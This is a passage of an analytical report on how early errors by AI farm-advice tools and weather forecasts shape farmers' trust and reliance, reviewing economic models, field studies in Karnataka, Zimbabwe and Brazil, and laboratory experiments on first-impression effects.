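Economists and statisticians study the same difficulty as a bandit problem, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options and learns about an option's payoff only by choosing it. Each choice therefore affects both the immediate payoff and what the person knows when making later choices. Learning is incomplete if the person settles on an option without finding out which one is best.

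Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who doesn't know how customers respond to price. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 50% in both cases, so customers' responses cannot help the seller tell the two apart. A seller who gives the second case a two-thirds probability, and who thinks only about the next sale, will calculate that 1 is the best price. The seller will therefore keep charging 1 and never learn which case is true, even though 1 is the wrong price in both.

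Giving up an AI tool is like charging that price. Harvests without the tool will be the same whether the tool is good or bad, so the farmer can't learn from them that giving it up was a mistake.

People who plan for the long run can fall into this trap too. Harrison and colleagues credit the economist Michael Rothschild with showing, in 1974, that a seller who follows the best possible long-run plan may still fail to learn the truth. The result of a related model by Andrew McLennan depends on the seller valuing future profits less than present ones. Experimenting costs money now and pays off later, so beyond some point a sensible seller stops. A farmer can therefore reasonably give up on a tool, given what they know, even if the tool is better than they think.

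Harrison and colleagues remedied the short-sighted seller's problem with two modified versions of the seller's rule, both designed to avoid the uninformative price. Under either version, the seller's total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the truth from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. For a farmer, the equivalent would be to keep consulting the tool occasionally when its answers can be checked.

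### Reading later answers in the light of the first

Farmers who keep using a tool may still fail to correct a bad first impression. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model confirmatory bias, the tendency to misinterpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. In their model, a person decides between two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. Evidence arrives one piece at a time, and each piece has the same probability of favoring the true hypothesis. When a piece contradicts the person's current belief, the person misreads it as support with a fixed probability, q. The person does not notice these misreadings and otherwise follows Bayes' theorem.

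Suppose a good tool is right 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, and a farmer has the good one. Its first answer is wrong, so the farmer leans towards thinking the tool is bad. If q is 0.5, the farmer now misreads half of the right answers, perhaps by crediting the rain for the good harvest that followed. The farmer therefore perceives failure 62.5% of the time, which is the 25% when the tool is wrong plus half of the 75% when it is right. Because the tool appears to be wrong more often than right, continued use tends to strengthen the false belief.

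With these numbers, Rabin and Schrag calculate that about 13% of people end up practically certain of the wrong hypothesis, even after unlimited evidence. Their formulas give about a 48% chance of this outcome if the first answer is misleading and about 2% if it is accurate. If q is 1, people permanently believe whichever hypothesis the first piece of evidence supports. If q is below one-third, the bias only delays learning, and everyone in this example eventually reaches the truth.

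Weak evidence makes the bias much more harmful. In another of their examples, each piece of evidence points to the truth only 55% of the time, and a person starts out 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis. If the person misreads a third of the contrary evidence, they have a 79% chance of never giving up the mistaken belief. Harvests are weak evidence about fertiliser advice, so a farmer could plausibly be in this position. The model is symmetrical, so a lucky first answer could also keep a farmer trusting a bad tool.

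Rabin and Schrag also review psychological experiments in which this seems to happen. In one, by John Darley and Paget Gross, 70 undergraduates judged a nine-year-old girl's abilities after a film and fact sheet presented her as coming from either a prosperous or a poor background. Those who judged her reading right away put it at a grade level of 4.29 for the prosperous version and 3.90 for the poor one. Others first watched a second film, identical for everyone, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success, yet their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

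First impressions seem to matter to professionals too. *First Impression Bias* (Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues, 2021) found that stock analysts made more pessimistic forecasts about a firm if it had done especially badly in the year before they began following it, and more optimistic ones if it had done especially well. Negative impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects. The closest parallel to farm advice may be an experiment on financial advisers by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, who conclude that clients' confirmation bias reinforces their first impression of an adviser.

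None of these studies involved software. Rabin and Schrag expect less bias when feedback is objective, such as the answers to a multiple-choice test, and laboratory experiments with AI usually give objective feedback. If Rabin and Schrag are right, such experiments may understate how long a bad first impression lasts on a farm, where the farmer has to interpret a yellow leaf or a disappointing harvest.

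Rabin and Schrag distinguish misreading evidence from no longer paying attention to it, which can be a reasonable way to save effort. If a farmer has stopped paying attention, a clear record of the tool's recent successes might persuade them to use it again, but a farmer who misreads evidence may find reasons to discount the same record.

### Giving some answers more weight

A person might also remember the first answer more vividly and give it more weight. If the first answer counts three times, an early failure leaves the farmer at 0.76 after ten answers and a late one at 0.90, as the table shows. But the most recent answer could equally stand out, in which case late errors would do more damage than early ones. Biswas and colleagues cite research that has found each pattern, and one study in which people gave the latest outcome the most weight. Experiments that vary when the errors occur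 could show which pattern holds for AI advice.

The updating rule assumes that the tool stays the same. If the tool may have changed, it is sensible to give recent answers more weight. A farmer who knows of an update may discount earlier mistakes, while one who sees an error after months of good advice may suspect that an update has made the tool worse, and may react more strongly than the rule implies. Both responses make early errors matter less relative to late ones. So a belief that the tool has changed can't explain why an early error would do lasting harm, unless the farmer has already stopped using the tool and never hears about the new version.

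### What people report after each answer

In the three-task experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every trial and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. On average, these estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implied. If every participant had adjusted this little, one early error would have had little effect on anyone.

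Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data, 7,200 trials from 240 participants, in *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026). The reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of trials. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as the rule implied. The earlier average had therefore combined many reports that didn't change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount. The 95% figure covers only the reports that changed, so it doesn't show that participants were learning correctly.

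Participants were more likely to change their report when the result was further from what they expected, as when someone who trusted the assistant saw it fail. They were also somewhat more likely to change it after a failure than after an equally surprising success. Participants changed their reports in about 37% of the first three trials of a task and in 29% to 33% of the later ones. This fits the idea that people's views are most open to change at the start, though participants may also have grown tired of moving the slider. Whether the assistant's first answer was right did not predict who would then leave their report unchanged throughout the task.

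Biswas and colleagues warn that a participant's belief can change even when their report does not. For example, the estimate of the farmer with S = 20 falls from 0.80 to 0.76 after a first failure, but if the farmer rounds to the nearest ten, the report stays at 80%. After a second failure the estimate is 0.73 and the report drops to 70%, which makes the farmer appear to have ignored the first error and overreacted to the second. Other participants may have thought a small change was not worth reporting.

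The experiment also provides only weak evidence about which cause produces order effects. To test their method, the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule and checked whether the method could identify that rule from ten trials. It identified one rule, which gave more weight to recent answers, 4% of the time. A log of one FarmerChat user's questions and ratings would contain even less information, since it would cover about five answers on average.

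Differences between people can also look like the effects of an error. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the belief. Sometimes a participant who was almost certain hardly changed their belief when the recommendation contradicted it, presumably because they had decided that the AI was wrong. On the next task, these participants revised their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% in other cases, as though the apparent mistake had halved the AI's influence. But when the analysis compared each participant with their own usual behaviour, and allowed for the round and the recommendation, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the original gap arose because stubborn people are more likely both to dismiss a recommendation and to ignore the next one. Similarly,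 farmers who stop using AI advice after an error may include many who were about to stop anyway.

### When quitting early makes sense

Whether a farmer should try the tool again after a failure depends partly on how many decisions lie ahead. Take the farmer whose estimate of the tool's accuracy has fallen to 0.53 and whose own judgement is right 60% of the time. By following the tool once more, the farmer loses 0.07 of a right decision on average (0.60 − 0.53). But there is a 53% chance that the tool's answer will be right, which would raise the estimate to 0.65 and make following the tool better than the farmer's own judgement by 0.05 of a right decision each time after that. With three later decisions, the expected gain is 0.53 × 0.05 × 3, or about 0.08, slightly more than the loss. With only one, it is about 0.03, and the farmer should stop using the tool. A farmer who expects to use the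 tool for years should therefore be slow to abandon it after one failure, while someone who grows the crop for a single season may have little reason to continue.

A farmer with a good alternative also has more reason to stop using the tool after an early error. If an expert grower's own judgement is right 90% of the time and the tool's first answer is wrong, the tool would have to give 12 right answers in a row before the grower's estimate of its accuracy exceeded 90%. The same reasoning applies to a farmer with a reliable extension worker nearby or a better chatbot on the same phone.

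High stakes favour quitting when the next decision is much bigger than the later ones, or when the family could not recover from the loss. Doubling the stakes of every decision doesn't change whether another trial is worthwhile, because it doubles both what the farmer could lose and the value of what the farmer learns. But a household that risks its only maize crop on a tool that has just failed may have no money for seed next season if the advice is wrong again, even if the tool is accurate in the long run. High stakes are a much weaker reason to quit if the farmer can try the advice on a few rows instead.

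## What farmers do after a wrong weather forecast

Rain forecasts allow a cleaner test of these ideas than most farm advice, because farmers can check a forecast without acting on it. The next forecast comes within days, or within a year for some services. The most detailed evidence comes from coffee growers in the Indian state of Karnataka. Forecasters are also said to have lost farmers' trust for years after two older episodes, in Zimbabwe and north-east Brazil, but the evidence for this is more limited.

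### Games with forecasts that failed by chance

Surendra and colleagues studied a new service that gave coffee growers a rain forecast by voice call. The Coffee Board of India ran it with Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone. The forecasts came from a conventional weather model, not from AI, but the farmers' situation was much the same, since a new source gave them predictions and some were wrong. In a survey before the launch, 91% of farmers already got forecasts from somewhere else, but only about a third trusted them.

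In 2023, before the service began, 1,212 farmers played games for small cash prizes. In one game, the farmer advised an imaginary trader which of two villages to sell in. A tea seller does better in the rain, so a village with a 90% chance of rain was a better choice than one with a 60% chance. The farmer also staked between one and five points on the decision. The researchers then drew the weather at random using the stated chance, so a 90% forecast failed one time in ten.

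After a correct forecast, farmers picked the better village 87.5% of the time. After an incorrect one, they did so about 3 percentage points less often and staked about 0.3 points less than their usual 4.2. Losing points might lead anyone to bet less, but it is no reason to pick the village with the worse odds. The stated chances were exactly right by design, so farmers could learn nothing about the next forecast from a wrong one, although they had no way to confirm that the chances were right.

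The false alarms in the games also lowered what farmers offered to pay for the actual phone service, which had not yet made any forecasts. Farmers made these offers after the games, under rules that gave them a reason to offer what the service was worth to them. Those who had seen at least one false alarm offered 2.7 rupees a month less, about a tenth of the average offer of 26 rupees.

### Fewer answered calls after a false alarm

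The service started in stages between April and August 2024 and enrolled 27,120 farmers. Every five days, it called them with a rain forecast for the next five days. Surendra and colleagues counted a false alarm when the forecast gave at least a 50% chance of rain and none fell, and a missed event when the forecast was for no rain and rain fell. Because nobody can choose which forecasts will fail, they treated the errors as a natural experiment, as if they had been randomly assigned.

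Farmers answered 60.6% of calls when the previous forecast had been right. After a false alarm, the rate was 9.2 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15%. This estimate adjusts for characteristics such as age and farm size but still compares different farmers with one another. A second estimate, which uses individual fixed effects to compare each farmer with the same farmer at other times, is a fall of 4.5 points, or about 7%.

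Missed events made farmers 2.7 percentage points less likely to answer in the first comparison, though that drop could be due to chance, and 3.4 points less likely in the second. The data include few missed events because most of the calls came during the monsoon, when forecasters rarely predict dry weather, so they can't show which kind of error discourages farmers more.

Farmers seemed to distinguish large errors from small ones. When some rain fell but less than forecast, the share of calls they answered dropped by 3.2 percentage points by the first method and 1.2 by the second, about a third of the drop when no rain fell at all.

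The 342,693 calls represent perhaps only a few hundred separate forecasts, because there were 21 forecast areas and about 13 calls per farmer, and every farmer in an area got the same weather and the same error. Dry weather may also have affected whether farmers were free to answer the phone. The researchers adjusted for recent rainfall, but if forecasts of dry weather were rare, most dry spells were also false alarms, and their effects are hard to separate. The games help separate them, because farmers became warier after a failed forecast even when no real weather was involved.

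### Who reacted most

The fall in answered calls was larger for some farmers than for others.

| Comparison | Fall after a false alarm | Fall for the other farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse farmers vs others | 12.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Growers of Arabica, the more weather-sensitive coffee, vs others | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| No working irrigation vs irrigation | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Areas with less variable rainfall vs more variable | 11.1 | 6.2 |
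| At least one error in the first five forecasts vs none | 12.9 | 8.3 |

Surendra and colleagues describe all of these as within-farmer comparisons, like the 4.5-point estimate, but the falls are too large to match it. Every farmer either has working irrigation or doesn't, so the overall fall should lie between the two groups' figures of 8.6 and 10.2 points. The figures in the table therefore match the larger estimate of 9.2 points, and the true falls may be about half as big. The differences between groups are probably more reliable than the size of the fall in each group.

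The first three rows suggest that farmers with more to lose from bad weather react more strongly to an error. This is understandable but unfortunate, since these farmers have the most to gain from a good forecast and answering the next call takes only a minute. In the fourth row, however, farmers in areas with variable rainfall reacted less, even though they are also at risk. The researchers think this is because forecasts are more valuable to them. These farmers may also be used to rain that nobody predicted, and so forgive a forecaster more easily.

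### Five correct forecasts at the start

The last row of the table is the most relevant to early errors. Surendra and colleagues give two figures for this result that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they report the 36% weaker reaction to later errors mentioned earlier, but in their results section, they put the difference at 4.6 percentage points, or around 7%.

Both figures come from the same estimate in the appendix. A false alarm lowered the answer rate by 12.9 percentage points among farmers who had already had an error in their first five forecasts, and by 8.3 points among those who had not. The gap of 4.6 points is 36% of the 12.9-point fall, and between 7% and 8% of the usual answer rate of about 60%. The 36% is the better measure of how much a good start protects a service from later errors, but the protection amounts to only about five more answered calls per hundred after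 a false alarm.

The researchers adjusted for how many correct forecasts each farmer had received, so they think the first forecasts count for more than later ones. But that adjustment applies only to how often farmers answer in general. It doesn't allow for the possibility that farmers who have seen a better overall forecast record react less to a new error. Farmers who received five correct forecasts at the start will usually have seen a better record by the time of the false alarm, so the simple updating rule could still explain the difference.

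A more direct test for lasting harm is to follow farmers whose first forecast was wrong. Farmers usually answered 55% of their calls. Those whose first forecast was a false alarm answered 1.1 percentage points fewer of their later calls, which could be chance, and those whose first forecast missed an event answered 3.9 points fewer. Farmers with a wrong first forecast also had, on average, one more error on their record than the others, so these gaps don't show that a first error does more damage than a later one. But the gaps are small enough to show that very few farmers abandoned the service because of one bad forecast at the start.

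### Trust, decisions and answered calls

The researchers also surveyed a little over 600 users by phone at least two months after the service began. Those whose first five forecasts had all been correct were 17 points more likely to trust the service's forecasts. The estimated difference in their likelihood of having used the forecasts for a farming decision in the past month was zero, but the margin of error was about 26 points in either direction, so the survey was too small to tell whether the extra trust led to extra reliance.

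A recent error had the opposite pattern. Farmers whose latest forecast was a false alarm were 14.5 points less likely to report relying on the service for a decision in the past month, compared with a usual 54%. Their trust was only 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Their use of forecasts from all sources didn't fall detectably either, so some may have turned to another forecaster.

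But a month contains about six forecasts, and the false alarm was only the last of them, so it could not have changed what a farmer had decided three weeks earlier. Some of the 14.5-point fall must therefore come from how farmers remembered their decisions, or from how willing they were to credit the service for them.

Answering a forecast call is different from relying on the forecast appropriately. A farmer can answer the call and ignore the forecast. A farmer who misses the call can still hear the forecast from a neighbour, since 79% of surveyed users shared forecasts with others.

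In a small part of the study, which surveyed 334 farmers, those without the service expected the right category of rainfall 36.5% of the time, and those with it did so about 15 percentage points more often. The evidence is weak, but if the difference is real, a farmer who stopped listening after a false alarm lost useful information. The service told farmers that its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the district. Those figures are a poorer guide to its usefulness, because in a wet monsoon a farmer who expected rain every week would often be right too.

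### Explaining that forecasts can be wrong

Stating the uncertainty in a forecast did not make farmers more forgiving of false alarms, as it might have if they abandoned forecasts because they expected certainty. The service gave some villages a percentage chance of rain and others only an expected amount. A false alarm lowered the answering rate by 9.8 points among farmers who heard the percentage and by 8.3 points among those who heard only the amount.

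Surendra and colleagues then tried a fuller explanation. Among the villages that got percentages, they randomly chose about half to receive six extra calls between August and October. The recording explained that an 80% chance of rain means rain 8 times out of 10, and that forecasts may occasionally be inaccurate. It also advised farmers to combine the forecasts with other trustworthy local information and their own experience.

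The extra calls with explanations slightly softened farmers' reaction to errors. Raising the share of wrong forecasts by 10 percentage points lowered the share of forecast calls that farmers answered by 9.9 points in villages without the explanations and by 9.2 points in villages with them. But the share of forecast calls answered was about 3 points lower overall among farmers who got the explanations. The researchers' estimates imply that the explanations would have slightly reduced answering even if every forecast had been wrong.

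The researchers suspect call fatigue. Farmers also answered fewer of the ordinary calls about growing coffee, which supports this because those calls had nothing to do with forecast errors. But in the phone survey, farmers who got the explanations were also 8 points less likely to trust forecasts in general, so repeated reminders that forecasts can be wrong may also have done some harm. Either way, the trial mostly tested the downside of making additional calls, and a sentence of explanation inside the forecast call might work better.

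### The drought that did not come to Zimbabwe

Seasonal forecasts are a harder case because the farmer gets only one result a year. By mid-1997, a strong El Niño was developing. El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa. Forecasters from the region met in Zimbabwe that September and agreed on a joint forecast. The researcher Anthony Patt describes what followed in an article published by Tudor Rose.

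For Zimbabwe's main rains, from January to March 1998, the forecasters gave a 50% chance of below-normal rain, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 15% chance of above-normal rain. These categories divide past years into three equal groups, so without a forecast each would have about a 33% chance. The forecasters therefore considered below-normal rain more likely than usual, and near-normal rain slightly more likely too.

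Newspapers and broadcasters reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many farmers took the forecast to mean no rain at all. Banks restricted credit, and many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and some because they could not get a loan. Near-normal rain then fell, and critics accused the weather services of misleading people into a smaller harvest.

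The forecast had hardly failed by its own terms, since it gave what happened more than a one-in-three chance. The error was mostly in the version that reached the farmers. When a farmer planted less because the bank refused a loan, the bank, rather than the farmer, was relying on the forecast, and the farmer bore the consequences of the bank's decision.

It is also unclear how many farmers acted on the forecast. Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai (2001), in *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe*, surveyed farmers in the country's communal farming areas about that season. Almost all of them had their own forecasts, based on local signs, and these generally agreed with the official one. Although they expected a dry year, most farmers did not act on the information. Farmers in the drier zones were the most likely to believe the official forecast and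 to think afterwards that it had been correct.

Patt writes that events in Zimbabwe and Brazil "suggested" that one perceived error could lower trust for years. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. According to IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005), researchers who began work in four Zimbabwean villages in September 2000 found a fair degree of scepticism about forecasts. In Patt's later workshops, only about 10% of the farmers who had heard the forecast elsewhere reported using it to change a decision. But nobody seems to have measured the same farmers' trust before 1997, so we can't tell how much of this scepticism was new.

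Another forecast had failed in the meantime. Forecasters predicted above-average rain in southern Africa for January to March 1999, but less than average fell, according to the British development research institute ODI (1999). Farmers who distrusted forecasts in 2000 may have been thinking of two errors in opposite directions.

Even if farmers' trust did stay low for years, they may have been reasonable. In the earlier example of the updating rule, four right answers were needed to make up for one error. Four forecasts would take 20 days in Karnataka, where one came every five days, but four years with one seasonal forecast a year.

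### Seed, credit and forecasts in north-east Brazil

Ceará, a poor, drought-prone state in north-east Brazil, has its own forecasting agency, Funceme. For *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues surveyed 484 rural families there in 1998 and 120 in 2000, and interviewed officials and farmers.

Funceme's reputation peaked in 1992, after the state government used its drought forecast to prepare. The governor toured the countryside to vouch for the forecast, and later accounts credited it with saving much of the harvest, though Lemos and colleagues found that those accounts exaggerated the benefit. The next year, Funceme predicted that the drought would end, but the state had one of its driest seasons ever. The agency's president left soon afterwards. Because this failure followed a celebrated success, it was not strictly an early one, and the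 success may have raised expectations that no seasonal forecast could meet.

In 1997, Funceme forecast below-average and irregular rain. It rained at the start of the season, and people harshly criticised the agency for being wrong. By the middle of the season the rain had stopped, and the forecast turned out to be right. But Lemos and colleagues report that the initial impression that the forecast was wrong persisted despite the agency's efforts to correct it. This looks much like the confirmatory bias in the theory of early experience, although it is the researchers' account of public opinion, not a measurement of individual farmers' beliefs.

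The state had also tied seed and credit to the forecasts. Under one programme, officials released good seed only after Funceme issued a favourable forecast and found enough moisture in the soil. The Bank of Brazil released loans only once the agency considered the rainy season secure. Many farmers concluded that they had no seed or credit because of Funceme. Farmers in Karnataka could freely ignore a forecast, but in Ceará a drought forecast could keep farmers from planting even if they didn't believe it. Some of the anger that looks like lost trust in the forecasts may have been anger at the agency's power. The state government later ended the link between the forecasts and farmers' access to seed and credit.

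In interviews, people also expected Funceme, as a scientific agency, to be right all the time, but were more forgiving of the local "rain prophets", who predict the season from natural signs. Funceme was partly responsible for this stricter standard because it had publicly claimed that science was superior. A developer who promotes an AI tool as more accurate than local knowledge could be held to the same standard.

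Despite this distrust, virtually all of the surveyed households knew of Funceme and still followed its forecasts on radio or television. A generation later, people across the state still waited anxiously for the forecast every January, and many still called the forecasts wrong, according to CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work* (2023). One farmer, Dona Maria, said in 2022 that she gives the forecasts little importance because the predicted rain falls in other towns but not in hers.

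Her complaint shows why today's distrust shouldn't be traced back to 1993. Funceme gives the chances of rain for a large region over three months, but she judges the forecast by whether rain falls in her own municipality. Judged that way, it will be wrong somewhere every year, and farmers will have new reasons for distrust however accurate it becomes. CASTAC adds that rural people hear conflicting forecasts from other agencies and companies and associate them all with Funceme, so the agency may also take the blame for other forecasters' mistakes.

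### India's AI monsoon forecasts

In 2025, tens of millions of Indian farmers received AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. Many farmers sow with the first lasting rains, and if a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. The first season seems to have gone well. The programme's organisers reported that the forecasts correctly predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance.

In a randomised trial reported in *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) gave farmers in some of 250 villages in the state of Telangana a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected cultivated less land. Those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. Surendra and colleagues cite the trial's finding that farmers were willing to pay an average of $1.08 for the forecast.

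If farmers respond this much to a forecast, errors will be expensive. A farmer who wrongly expects late rain may leave land unplanted, as some did in Zimbabwe, and one who wrongly expects early rain may spend money on a crop that fails. These losses are much bigger than an unhelpful five-day forecast is likely to cause, so the mild reactions in Karnataka may understate how strongly farmers would react to such errors. The trial did not measure what farmers do after a wrong forecast.

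Evidence about the AI programme itself is weaker. According to the Press Information Bureau, 31% to 52% of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions after the forecasts, mainly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. The government's own farm helpline carried out the surveys, and some farmers may have wanted to please the caller. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how many would have changed their plans anyway. Still, many farmers seem to have been willing to act on a new source in its first year.

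On 15 May 2026, the India Meteorological Department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, by 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). It arrived late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño*). June and July brought 13% less rain than the long-term average, and by August the private forecaster Skymet put the chance of drought at 70% (Sharma, 2026, *Skymet Downgrades Monsoon 2026 Forecast to Drought (-15% of LPA)*).

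The weather office, not the AI programme, issued the 26 May forecast, so the monsoon's late arrival does not show that the AI forecasts failed. But farmers may not distinguish between the two. The weather office launched its own AI monsoon model that same month (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). A farmer in Bihar who hears one date on the radio and gets another by text message may blame whichever source comes to mind, as people in Ceará do with Funceme.

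If the Karnataka results apply, farmers whose first AI forecasts were right in 2025 should be somewhat more tolerant of an error in 2026. The government could test this by comparing districts where the 2026 AI forecast was right with districts where it was wrong, to see where farmers still use the AI forecast to time their sowing in 2027.

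## Experiments on early and late errors by AI systems

In a laboratory, unlike in the Karnataka forecast study, researchers can give everyone the same answers and change only their order. Psychologists call it a primacy effect, or first-impression effect, when early errors do more lasting harm, and a recency effect when late errors do more harm. Experiments with AI and robots have found both.

### Insect photos shown to experts and novices

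In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photos of insects and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. Shading on each photo marked the features behind the identification. The names were right for 19 of the 40 photos (47.5%). Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong names first. Participants judged for themselves whether each name was right, and after every five photos they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

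The final sample had 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about insects. The order affected only the people with training. Trained people who saw the wrong names first reported lower average trust over the session than any other group. The effect was large, with the combination of training and order accounting for about 20% of the variation in average trust that neither factor explained separately.

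However, average trust over a session is a poor test of a lasting effect. Suppose a person follows the simple updating rule, starts by expecting 80% accuracy with a strength of 2, and counts every answer equally. Their eight estimates would average 0.78 if the right names came first and 0.25 if the wrong names came first, but both sequences would end at 0.49. A big gap in average trust would therefore appear even if first impressions had no special effect.

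Participants' views at the end are more informative. Trained participants who had seen the correct names first gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen the wrong names first, although both groups had seen the same 40 answers. On a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.055). The comments suggest that some people held on to a bad first impression. Of the 27 trained participants who saw the wrong names first, only eight said their trust had risen, while 11 said they had never trusted the system and five said their trust had fallen, even though the later names were all correct. One noticed that the system had improved but wrote that "by then I distrusted" it.

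Novices trusted the system about equally whether its errors came early or late, and they overestimated its accuracy. They probably missed many of the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could recognise errors might react as the trained participants did. A farmer may be an expert on some questions and a novice on others, so a chatbot that misidentifies a common weed in its first week could lose more trust than one that misidentifies a rare virus, even if the mistake about the virus costs the farmer more.

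Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake "blatant" if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. In four experiments, they found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes. In the first experiment, increasing people's expertise weakened this effect. Knowledge may therefore help people both notice subtle mistakes and recognise when a blatant one is weak evidence about the rest of the advice.

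### A good start and worse decisions

The insect experiment measured trust, but participants didn't have to make any decisions, so it can't show whether the order of errors affected reliance. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave students a task with right and wrong answers. Using 30 cooking videos, the students had to decide whether kitchen staff followed each rule on a list, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. An AI tool searched the videos for actions and objects, and the students could also watch the videos themselves.

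The tool found some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on things it found well and four on things it found badly. A ninth rule checked whether students were paying attention. Of the 110 students in the final sample, 57 began with the rules that suited the tool and 53 with those that didn't.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first got fewer rules wrong, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. But they also underestimated how well the tool found the things it was good at. Their estimates were lower than the other group's by a similar margin, and they were less confident in them. The two groups did not differ detectably in how they rated the tool on the things it was bad at. Half of the students could see explanations of why the tool had matched a video to a search, but these did not reduce their mistakes.

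Nourani and colleagues conclude that seeing the system's strengths first led students to over-rely on it. Consistent with this, these students reported using the explanations more. But they took about as long as the other group and ran about as many searches per rule. Their mistakes may also have come from fatigue, because they reached the hardest rules at the end, while the other group worked on them when fresh.

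If the conclusion is right, early errors can improve people's decisions even while making their view of the tool less accurate. Early errors were useful here because the students could check the videos, whereas a farmer would find it harder to check a diagnosis.

### Three sessions in a week

In each of those experiments, people used the tool in one sitting of about 20 minutes. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent and a supermarket nearby. Only one of the 12 houses met them all, and participants earned 25 pence for finding it. They could look through the houses themselves or click for a suggestion, and could check the details of a suggested house before submitting it.

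In each session, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers used all eight possible orders over the three sessions and assigned 24 to 26 of the 201 participants to each. At the end of every session, participants filled in a 12-question trust scale.

People who had only one good session reported more trust, averaged over the three sessions, if it came first than if it came last. This average has the same flaw as the one in the insect experiment. When two of the three sessions were good, the order made no significant difference. People who had a bad session followed by two good ones trusted the system more after each good session.

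The published figures on use allow a fairer test. By the start of the third session, some participants had had a good session followed by a bad one, and others had had a bad session followed by a good one. The table pools groups with the same history and shows how many participants asked for a suggestion in the first search of the first and third sessions, before seeing any of that session's advice.

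| First two sessions | People | Asked for advice, start of session 1 | Asked for advice, start of session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 51 | 73% | 75% |
| Good, bad | 50 | 70% | 58% |
| Bad, good | 52 | 69% | 65% |
| Bad, bad | 48 | 63% | 48% |

People whose bad session came first were slightly more likely to ask for advice at the start of the third session than people whose bad session came second. This is the opposite of a first-impression effect, but the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Groups this small can differ widely even after the same experience, as did the two groups of 24 combined in the bottom row, where 33% of one and 63% of the other asked for advice.

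Once they had seen a suggestion, most participants handled it well. They submitted 62% of the right suggestions and 15% of the wrong ones. Because they could check each house, a bad session did them little harm, and they could safely try the tool again.

The results cover only people who finished the experiment. Of the 255 who took part in the first session, 17% did not return for the second, despite a £1 bonus for doing so. If some of them left because of bad advice, the analysis excluded the participants most similar to farmers who stop using a tool.

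### Algorithm aversion and control

Kim, Yang and Zhang found a clearer first-impression effect in two experiments reported in *When Algorithms Err* (2023). Participants used a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error either soon after they started using it or after long use. The early error caused a large, lasting fall in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one. When participants had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

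This research grew out of work on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the human alternative. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, trace algorithm aversion to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They note that later studies also found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, when people saw the algorithm as competent or the task as objective. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which fits the finding about control.

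An experiment can show that people are harsher on algorithms than on humans only if it attributes the same errors to both. Herold and colleagues did this by showing people records of eight past stock-market predictions, each marked as a success or a failure, and asking whether they would rely on the ninth. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI model (the researchers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot), and others believed they came from a person. A third group saw the same records as the results of dice rolls. The analysis covered 810 people, each of whom judged 24 records.

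People did not hold failures against the AI more than against humans. When a record had mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of people who relied on the next prediction was 56 percentage points higher for AI and 61 points higher for humans.

The participants then learned how many of their own judgements had been right, and chose an AI or a human as the source for one more round. The researchers had arranged the results so that some people would do badly. In this group, 47% of the people who had judged AI predictions chose AI again, while 12% of the people who had judged human predictions chose a human again. This is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms in 2025, at least for picking stocks. But the participants had only read about the AI's failures and had not lost anything by following its advice.

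### When late errors did more harm

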